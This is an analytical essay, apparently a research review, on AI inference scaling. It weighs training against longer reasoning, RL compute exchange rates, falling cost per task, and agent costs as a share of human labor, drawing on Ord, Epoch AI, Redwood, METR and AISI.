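4. Count the gap between that height and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score as the gain from training, and the rest of the climb as the gain from longer reasoning.

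These are his results, in percentage points:

| Test | From training | From longer reasoning | Total | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

The gains from longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens per question on MATH level 5, the hardest problems in that set, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

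The gain from training can also be measured as a saving in tokens. On MATH level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so the 6-point gain from training is equivalent to roughly doubling the tokens. If this trend holds at lower token counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would match the older model's score with about half the tokens. The same calculation gives a saving of about 1.4x on the mock AIME and at least 4x on GPQA Diamond.

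If the cost of reaching a fixed score falls fourfold a year, those savings equal about six months of progress on MATH level 5, three months on the mock AIME and a year on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet four months after its predecessor, so when both models wrote short answers, the new one was roughly on trend in mathematics and well ahead of it in science. This supports the "on trend" reading, but only at the one token budget where the older model has a score.

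### Why the answers differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with thinking off. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, using two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg's method counts those points as gains from training, which would account for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or roughly 35% to 45%. By the same estimate, training accounts for 55% to 67% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 27% to 37% on the mock AIME. Training's average share over the three tests is a little under half, close to the even split that Ho and Berg found.

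The two analyses also use different units. Ord divides up the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg convert scores into training compute with a fitted S-curve, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If the older model scored 5% on the mock AIME, and training raised that to 9% and longer reasoning to 54%, then training supplies 8% of the gain in points but 20% on the S-curve's log-odds scale. If the older model scored 50% on MATH level 5, and the same two steps raised that to 56% and then 84%, the conversion lowers training's share slightly, from 18% to 15%. The starting scores are invented, but in these examples the units seem to matter less than the treatment of the extra tokens.

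Ord's straight line causes a similar problem near the bottom of a test. A real curve flattens out as it approaches zero, so a straight line can pass too low at the older model's token count and understate the gain from training. Ord accepted that this explains some of the extreme 92% figure. He reports that with every S-curve he fitted, the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

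The three-point margin of error on a GPQA Diamond score by itself means that training's share could be anywhere from a quarter to half. Ord's exact percentages are therefore less reliable than his general finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only a modest lead at equal token counts.

### A gain with no unique division

Ord also credits training with teaching the model to make productive use of much longer chains of thought. This makes any division of the gain partly arbitrary, because the longer reasoning was worth so much only after the training. An invented example, which borrows Ord's 6 and 28 points, shows the problem:

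| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 54% |
| Trained model | 56% | 84% |

The same four scores give two different splits of the 34-point gain, depending on which change comes first. If the developer trains the model and then lengthens its reasoning, training adds 6 points and longer reasoning adds 28, or 82% of the gain. If the developer lengthens the reasoning first, that adds 4 points and training adds 30, or 88% of the gain.

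Training alone adds 6 points and length alone adds 4, which leaves 24 points that appear only when the developer does both. Statisticians call this an interaction:

interaction = 84 − 56 − 54 + 50 = 24

Those 24 points appear only when both changes are made, so they can't be attributed to either one by calculation. Averaging the two orders gives training 18 points and length 16, but this splits the interaction in half by convention.

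Neither analysis includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with 30 times as many tokens, and we need that score to measure the interaction between training and longer reasoning for Claude. It would probably be low, since GPT-4o gained little from extra tokens on either AIME or GPQA Diamond. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similar, most of its successor's gain came from the interaction.

However, a model may not need much training to make good use of long reasoning. The *s1* model learned to do so from just 1,000 worked examples, although a stronger model that could already reason had written them. The training can be essential even if it uses only a small share of the compute.

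Which division to use therefore depends on the purpose. A company estimating how much the new accuracy will add to its bills needs Ord's version, because it pays for all the extra tokens. Someone comparing the models at equal cost should not subtract the 28 points, because the older model could not have gained them by writing more. In the invented table, the trained model leads by 6 points when both models write short answers and by 30 when both write long ones.

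### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's division covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) examined further increases in reinforcement learning (RL) and estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

The estimate starts from the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a later version that labels the axes with relative compute and shows that each covers a hundredfold range. Over that range, o1's AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

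That is 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and about 16 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. A line with half the slope needs twice as many tenfold increases to climb the same distance. In general, if I is the increase in inference compute and R is the increase in RL compute that matches it, then

R = I^(slope for inference / slope for RL)

With a ratio of exactly 2, an I of 100 gives an R of 10,000. Ord checked this against a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, which follows o1 and o3 through four tenfold increases in RL compute on another version of AIME. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%. The figures he read off the charts give somewhat lower estimates than his round number:

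| Reading | Points per tenfold increase in RL | RL needed for a rise from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly half the inference slope | 15 | 10,000x |
| o1 chart, 33% to 66% over 100x | 16.5 | 4,300x |
| o3 chart, 26% to 88% over 10,000x | 15.5 | 7,400x |

The estimate comes from an exponent, so small errors change it a lot. If the o1 readings are off by two points at each end, it could be anywhere from 1,800x to 14,000x. A safer claim is that RL compute needs to grow by thousands of times for AIME specifically, since Ord knew of no such training curves for other tests.

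Ord looked for indirect evidence in comparisons of OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, so his rule predicts that o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's comparison of the two models shows a reduction of about that size. GPT-5 also matches o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond with a third of the tokens, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But Ord inferred that increase from the pattern itself, so GPT-5 can't confirm the rule. Successive models also differ in more than their RL, and as Ord noted in his earlier essay, comparisons of public models count those other improvements as part of the RL gain.

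Ord then extended the estimate to pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. From Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, he took a rough rule that 100 times the training compute gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute. Since he estimated that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one of those steps would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

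This figure is much less certain than the 10,000x because it squares a rough exchange rate. Jones's rate for Hex, 15 times the search for ten times the training, would give about 50,000x. Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100 times the inference would give anywhere from 10,000x to 100,000,000x.

Even at such low returns, the early gains took little compute because developers had started with so little RL. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much RL would raise the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL already used about as much compute as pre-training. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000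 graphics processors with five data centers as large as the one that held them all, and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps from RL that used relatively little compute, after which most gains would have to come from more inference compute.

### Replies to Ord's estimate

Ord wrote *How Well Does RL Scale?* partly to answer people who had disputed his emphasis on inference. In a discussion under the essay, he names Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI. By Ord's account, Hendrycks had argued that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You had argued that the increase in token budgets was a one-time event and that further gains would come from more RL.

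Ord thought his charts were clear evidence against both Hendrycks's claim and You's. The Claude data count against Hendrycks's claim at short answer lengths. They have little bearing on You's claim, which concerns later generations, and Ord's comparisons partly support it. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, and a threefold saving in tokens equals more than nine months of progress at fourfold a year, if each model used the same compute per token. That is a gain at fixed compute, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it came from RL. Ord has a good reply about future gains, because increasing RL further takes much more compute once it uses about as much as pre-training.

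Another participant in that discussion objected that Ord had compared the rising parts of the curves and ignored where they level off. The commenter argued that more RL lets a model reach scores that an earlier one could not reach with any amount of inference compute, and asked whether Grok 4 before its reinforcement learning would match the finished model if given 100 times the inference compute. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but said his point was that users then have to pay for it. The two largely agreed about the mechanism, but Ord doubted that many customers would pay 100 times as much per question, while the commenter expected them to pay for longer and more valuable tasks.

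Ord also conceded that he had put one conclusion too strongly. The October essay said that AI developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". The paper version says that they may be losing that ability.

A commenter named Jacob found a gap in Ord's explanation. Ord had linked the shallow slope to his earlier calculation that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. But a constant inefficiency only shifts a log-linear curve to the right without changing its slope. The slope flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. Jacob suggested that longer answers could have this effect, since the model gets one right-or-wrong mark per answer, however many tokens it writes.

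Ord then estimated how large the effect might be. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Accuracy that rises by a constant amount per tenfold increase in steps would then rise by half that amount per tenfold increase in compute. This matches the slope Ord had observed, provided that RL otherwise scales as well as inference does. He was unsure of the assumptions. If they hold, the 10,000x figure is partly a result of letting answers lengthen during training, and developers could improve on it by controlling their length. Jacob expected RL to need 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training, far below Ord's million.

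OpenAI did not disclose whether o1's answers also grew longer during training. If they did, some of the improvement in its training chart came from longer reasoning, and RL would add even less at a fixed token count than Ord estimated.

The most detailed reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that for tasks a model can already solve with more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. It also agrees that RL opens up new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so the cost burden of longer reasoning may not last. It also doubts the 10,000x figure because the evidence on RL is thin, with no numbers on the chart axes, slopes read off a few points and many details unknown. The objection about the axes no longer applies, since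 Ord's paper had already included the labelled version.

Epoch AI gives more weight to another point, that better RL methods can make the slope steeper. It cites an experiment in which a method called Scaled RL gained accuracy more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used alternative, on comparable tests. If better methods doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, a given multiple of RL compute would raise accuracy as much as the same multiple of inference compute, and Ord's 10,000x would fall to 100x. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it is unclear whether the improvement carries over. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost, and Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made considerable progress since.

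Under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Peter argued that comparing public models can't show how much of the gains came from training and how much from longer reasoning, because each new release changes the starting model, the training and the test settings together. He wanted comparisons at fixed budgets over several generations, with one factor changed at a time. He also pointed out that later models may not need the longer reasoning. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them with fewer tokens. A gain that first required more inference compute then comes from training.

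## How fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls

If later models can reach the same answers with fewer tokens, as Peter suggested, the heavy spending behind the first reasoning results was temporary. Measuring how fast the cost falls is harder than it looks, because the price per token and the cost per task can move in opposite directions. This invented case ignores the small charge for reading the question:

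| | Older model | Newer model, short reasoning | Newer model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 | $2 |
| Output tokens per task | 500 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.005 | $0.002 | $0.04 |

The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the newer model needs twice as many tokens to reach the old score, so reaching it costs 40% as much as before. Getting the best score available costs eight times as much as before. Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper disagree partly because some track the price per token, while others track the cost of a fixed score or of the best score available.

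### Prices per token

The best-known figures are token prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is about 19-fold a year. Almost all of that period came before reasoning models, when answers were short, so the token price was a fair stand-in for the cost per task.

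Epoch AI measured how fast the token price of reaching milestones on six benchmarks fell. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The median was about 50-fold, or about 200-fold on data since January 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

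This method becomes misleading once the data include reasoning models. It treats a reasoning model with a low token price as a cheap way to reach a milestone, even if that model writes forty times as many tokens as the one it replaces.

Token prices fall much more slowly when the score isn't held fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell by 1.9x and 1.6x a year. These rates don't account for quality improvements within a tier, and this year's economy model is usually better than last year's.

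### Costs per task

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run a whole benchmark. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs. The team multiplied those counts by the lowest token prices it could find on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. It then fitted this equation:

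ln(cost of running the test) = a + b × (log-odds of the score) + c × (time in years)

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. If c is −1.6, the cost falls fivefold a year, and if c is −2.3, it falls tenfold.

For models on the cost-performance frontier, the cost of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year. Including all other models almost halved this rate. The SWE-bench estimate is much less certain than the others because it is based on 21 prices, compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond.

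Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rate is so far below Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they left out the earliest and perhaps most volatile period of the market, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

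Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Both trends can hold at once, as in the invented table, because last year's best score keeps getting cheaper to reach even though this year's best score costs more than last year's did when it was new.

In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI extended the per-task approach. For each score on five benchmarks, they found the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached it at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, between 2023 and 2026. It fell by 50% to 52% a quarter (16-fold to 19-fold a year) on the mathematics tests and by 39% to 43% (7-fold to 9-fold) on chess and other game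 puzzles.

They found that the cost of a performance level falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter on average, or roughly 75-fold a year. Two years later, the fall slows to 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. This pattern was clear on only three of the five benchmarks, but Gundlach's team found a similar difference between high and low scores. Studies of newly reached levels will therefore report a much faster fall than studies of older ones.

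In the report's main example, o3 scored 81.25% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The interval may be shorter, because Pplware dates o3 to 31 January 2025, when the smaller o3-mini was released, and the full o3 went on sale that April. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Luna scored 81.8% at low effort, so it probably achieved the cheap result with a short chain of thought.

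### An index that falls much more slowly

Statistical agencies usually measure prices across a whole market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of that kind from 21,024 posted prices. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model, then fitted an equation much like Gundlach's:

ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + (a separate term for each month)

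From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (0.51 in natural logs). Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores and choosing the benchmarks behind them gave annual declines of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, all far below 13-fold.

Much of the difference comes from which models each study counts. Epoch AI and Gundlach's team tracked the cheapest ways to reach a given score, while Zhu averaged over every model on sale, including expensive ones that few people may still use. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, a version of the index fell about 7-fold in 2025, or about 22-fold when models were weighted by the tokens customers bought. The prices people paid may therefore have fallen at roughly the rate Gundlach's team found, although this sample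 is small and covers only one year.

But following only the cheapest models doesn't close the gap. Among models above the January 2025 median of capability, the lowest token price fell only 1.6-fold a year, and among the top quarter it fell 2.3-fold. One likely reason is that a model has to do well overall to count as capable on Zhu's scale. In a study of GPQA Diamond alone, a small model that matches o3 on that test would count as a replacement for o3, even if it is worse at most other things.

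Half of the index's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models arrived at low prices. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini accounted for much of the February decline, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini for most of the September decline. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu also tested for signs that developers had trained on the benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks he could check behaved differently for newer models, which is consistent with contamination, though he notes that models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the yearly fall to between 1.4x and 1.5x. Estimates that hold a benchmark score fixed are presumably also vulnerable to contamination, a risk Emberson and Roodman acknowledge.

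His attempt to measure the cost per completed task failed, and the reason is instructive. These are his three estimates at equal capability, each made with a different version of the index:

| Months covered | Yearly change in cost per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | up 36% | down 46% to up 326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | up 120% | down 15% to up 475% |
| March to July 2026 | down 38% | down 77% to up 86% |

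Whether the trend rises or falls depends on the window, and every interval includes the possibility of no change. The first public version of the paper claimed a result for cost per task, but the November 2026 revision withdrew it. The result relied on token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. He also had counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so his figures can't contradict theirs.

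Estimates of the cost per task at a fixed score are the most relevant to inference compute, because they include the longer reasoning. By these estimates, the cost falls 5x to 13x a year on the tests they cover, and faster soon after a level is first reached. Zhu's work is a good reason to doubt that the saving is equally large for AI services in general.

### What makes the same score cheaper

Only part of this fall is a saving in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate that part by looking only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware because competing companies sell access to them. After dividing out the falling price of chips, they found a fall of about 3x a year, which they attributed to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate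 as 3.22x, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 6.8x.

If hardware also gets about 1.4 times cheaper a year, the combined decline is about 4.2x a year, close to Ord's fourfold rate, which he based on savings in training. A total of 5x to 10x would require another 1.2x to 2.4x a year from other sources, such as thinner profit margins on closed models.

**Training small models on a large model's output.** Distillation may be the largest cause of the 3x, because each token from a small model takes much less compute. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it released Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's solutions, including the 32-billion-parameter one that Ma and colleagues tested. OpenAI released o3-mini the same month at a low price but did not disclose whether it had distilled the model from a larger one.

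*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the 3x. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their output, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Cheap models that nearly match earlier, expensive flagships have continued to appear. Mowshowitz's *AI #188* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI pitched GPT-6.1 Sol as approaching the quality of its flagship, Astra, at the much lower price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Mowshowitz does not mention distillation, so Sol may not have been made that way.

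A developer can also spend more on training to make each answer cheaper, by training a small model on far more text than would be the best use of training compute alone. The venture capital firm a16z named this as a major reason why small models had improved by 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rate, under which a tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Part of the fall in cost per task therefore comes from moving spending from inference to training, which is worthwhile for a model that answers millions of questions.

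FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI found that o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on it, and that GPT-5.2 got about the same score eight months later with shorter chains totaling 5 million tokens. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. The price per token rose while the cost per task fell, the reverse of the invented example. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Gundlach's range.

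The usual estimates of how fast hardware gets cheaper measure how much arithmetic a dollar buys. But generating text one token at a time also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can pass data to each other. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. If chips have been improving at inference faster than at arithmetic, Gundlach's 3x figure for algorithms includes some savings that came from hardware. But Epoch's figures cover a later year, and there is no comparable estimate for 2024 and 2025.

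Better serving software lowers costs by packing more requests onto each chip or storing the model's internal numbers in fewer bits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that such work might yield 20x savings over a crude first version and perhaps 3x many months later. These savings run out because a chip can't be more than fully busy and a number can't take up less than one bit.

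Gundlach's team found that the cost of scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, but not for open-weight models, and suspected stronger competition. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a similar explanation from Emberson and Roodman for why new performance levels get cheaper so quickly. The first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman did not test this. If they are right, part of the early 75-fold fall in price came from shrinking profits, and the compute per task fell by less. Competition was still pushing prices down in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS.

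### How long the extra spending was needed

An expensive result was only briefly ahead of the cost trend if people with ordinary budgets can soon afford the same performance. Otherwise, the developer bought the gain with inference compute, and anyone who wants it has to keep paying for that compute.

o1-preview's result on GPQA Diamond became cheap. It scored 73.3%, and by the earlier middle estimates one answer cost about 36 cents, roughly 66 times as much as a GPT-4o answer. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna was scoring 81.25% for $0.0004 a question. A customer who had refused in September 2024 to pay more than GPT-4o's half a cent would have waited less than two years for better accuracy than o1-preview's, and would then have paid about a fourteenth of that limit.

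The wait was shorter than most of the measured rates would have predicted:

| Yearly fall in cost | Source of the rate | Time for a 66-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Zhu, price per token | 8.2 years |
| 4x | Ord's assumption | 3.0 years |
| 5x to 10x | Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a test | 2.6 to 1.8 years |
| 13x | Emberson and Roodman, cost per task | 1.6 years |
| 19x | GPT-3.5's level, 2022 to 2024, price per token | 1.4 years |

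The cost of matching o1-preview's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 900-fold in under two years, more than 35x a year and faster than any row in the table. Some of that drop may come from test preparation or lower profit margins, and GPQA Diamond is only one test. But even if compute fell only a tenth as much, it still kept up with Ord's fourfold rate. On ARC-AGI, the cost of matching o3-preview's best score also fell, by about 390-fold in a year.

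These falls in cost count against the view that reasoning models got their scores simply by spending more on inference. But like Scher's rates for training compute, the fast falls since 2024 include the effect of reasoning models themselves, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both appear in Zhu's index. The only rate in the table that comes almost entirely from before o1 is the 19x for GPT-3.5's level, and it describes a weak model when the market was new.

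The extra spending is still necessary at the current frontier. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose among models that cost the same to run. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast at constant cost, so roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, cost explained much less of the progress.

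Gundlach's team suggests that reinforcement learning helped more on those two tests without directly raising inference costs. This can be true even though Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attributed 92% of the gain on the same mock AIME to longer reasoning. Ord counted tokens from one developer's models at a fixed time, while Gundlach's team counted dollars across many models and 19 months. A model can write many more tokens without a matching rise in cost if the price per token is falling.

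Luna's price is what o1-preview's accuracy costs after developers have built several generations of expensive reasoning models and perhaps distilled smaller models from them. It isn't evidence that anyone could have built a half-cent model with that accuracy in 2024. If small models learn mainly from large ones, the later savings depend on somebody first paying for the expensive version.

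## Larger tasks or heavier spending: cost as a share of human cost

Cost per task is a good way to compare models on the same exam question. It becomes misleading once models do jobs that would take a person hours, because longer jobs need more tokens, just as they need more of a person's time. An agent that spends $50 on a day's programming costs less relative to human labor than one that spends $5 on a ten-minute fix.

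A fairer measure divides the agent's cost by what a person would have cost:

share of human cost = cost of the agent's attempt / (hours a person would need × hourly wage)

At $120 an hour for a software engineer, three invented jobs look like this:

| Job | Engineer's cost | Agent's share | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour task | $120 | 5% | $6 |
| 8-hour task | $960 | 5% | $48 |
| 1-hour task, with much more reasoning | $120 | 50% | $60 |

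The cost rises 8-fold from the first row to the second and 10-fold from the first to the third, so a chart of cost per task would show two similar increases. But the $48 buys eight times as much work, while the $60 buys the same hour of work, perhaps with a better chance of success. If the agent's cost stayed at 5% of the engineer's, an 80-hour job would cost $480 instead of $9,600. Another tenfold increase in spending on the 1-hour task would bring its cost to $600, five times the engineer's price.

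Failed attempts raise an agent's cost as a share of human cost. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each success, so a 5% share becomes 10% and a 50% share becomes 100%, even if checking the results costs nothing.

### Time horizons and Redwood Research's frontier

To apply this measure, researchers need to know how long each task would take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks at the research organization METR, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had AI agents attempt them, and fitted a curve for each agent:

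chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets the steepness, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures task size in human time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. Among the best models, the horizon doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter.

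Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses time horizons to argue that much of the growth in the cost of running agents is harmless. Redwood, an AI safety research group, attributes the growth to two causes. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, and they sometimes use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second cause because that kind of growth has to stop. Few customers have a reason to pay for an agent that costs as much as a person. But better models could keep moving to larger tasks at 5% of human cost for much longer.

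Redwood draws each model as a curve on logarithmic axes of budget and time horizon. The human curve is a straight line, since twice the money buys twice the hours of work. Redwood expects a model's curve to start with roughly the same slope, then flatten as tasks get too hard for the model. A more capable model is a little cheaper at every horizon, and its curve stays straight for longer. The charts use what Redwood calls "fake data", so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

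Costs can climb very quickly once the curve flattens. For tasks with results that are easy to check, Redwood suggests that there may be a long stretch where eight times the compute only doubles the time horizon. Suppose that an agent works at 5% of human cost on tasks of up to 8 hours and follows that poorer rate afterwards:

| Task length | Agent's cost | Engineer's cost | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
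| 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $48 | $960 | 5% |
| 16 hours | $384 | $1,920 | 20% |
| 32 hours | $3,072 | $3,840 | 80% |
| 64 hours | $24,576 | $7,680 | 320% |

Redwood suspects that progress during 2025 came mostly from models that could do longer tasks at the same low share of human cost. It allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on far more compute relative to human cost. A commenter on the post proposed testing this by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

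### What an hour of work costs an agent

Toby Ord had asked METR for the data behind such a test. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), METR replied that its total spending would not answer the question. METR wants to know the longest horizon a model can reach at any price, so it keeps adding tokens until the horizon stops rising. It sometimes spends just enough to reach that point and sometimes many times more.

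Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon of several models against cost. From it he read an hourly cost, meaning the cost of a task at a given horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. Dividing the hourly cost by a wage gives the share of human cost. He looked for each model's "sweet spot", the point on its curve with the lowest hourly cost, and for its saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The shares in this table use the $120 an hour that Ord read off the chart for a software engineer:

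| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per human hour | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | start of final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 290% |

These figures support Ord's main worry. GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a 2-hour task, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. As returns flattened, its cost rose to that of an engineer, and it still failed half the time. People who plan around a model's longest published horizon may therefore be assuming a price that nobody would pay.

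The exact shares are doubtful. The OpenAI models look far more expensive than the others, and Ord noted that METR's prices for them were still estimates based on o1's prices. He thought their true costs might be several times lower. If GPT-5 cost a quarter as much, its share on 2-hour tasks would be 25%. But a wrong price changes every point on the curve by the same factor, so hourly cost would still rise ninefold between 45-minute and 2-hour tasks.

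The chart is weaker evidence that hourly costs are rising over time. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and he called this "moderate evidence" that the costs are growing exponentially. But he had only a handful of models and did not plot hourly cost against release date. Two comparisons also go against a steady rise. Grok 4 came out well after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same hourly cost at its sweet spot. GPT-5, released four months after o3, cost about a third as much per hour on 2-hour tasks as o3 did on shorter ones.

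o3 is the strongest case for Ord's view that extra spending lifted METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues found that its horizon was significantly above the long-run trend, and on Ord's figures it reached that horizon at nearly three times the human price. Some of its lead was probably bought. Ord expected such models to become affordable only after a delay. If the cost of agents' work falls as fast as the cost of exam scores has, by 5x to 13x a year, GPT-5's ninefold gap would close in about 10 to 17 months.

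### Giving agents larger token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied the same question by varying agents' token limits. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of agents on hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and agents solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

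With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks approached $100 a run. At $120 an hour, $10 pays for five minutes of an engineer's time and $60 pays for half an hour.

AISI and Irregular also tracked the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It fell at first as budgets grew, because small budgets produced almost no successes. It then rose because extra tokens went to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it could not solve. The low point is similar to Ord's sweet spot, and spending beyond it buys more successes at a rising price.

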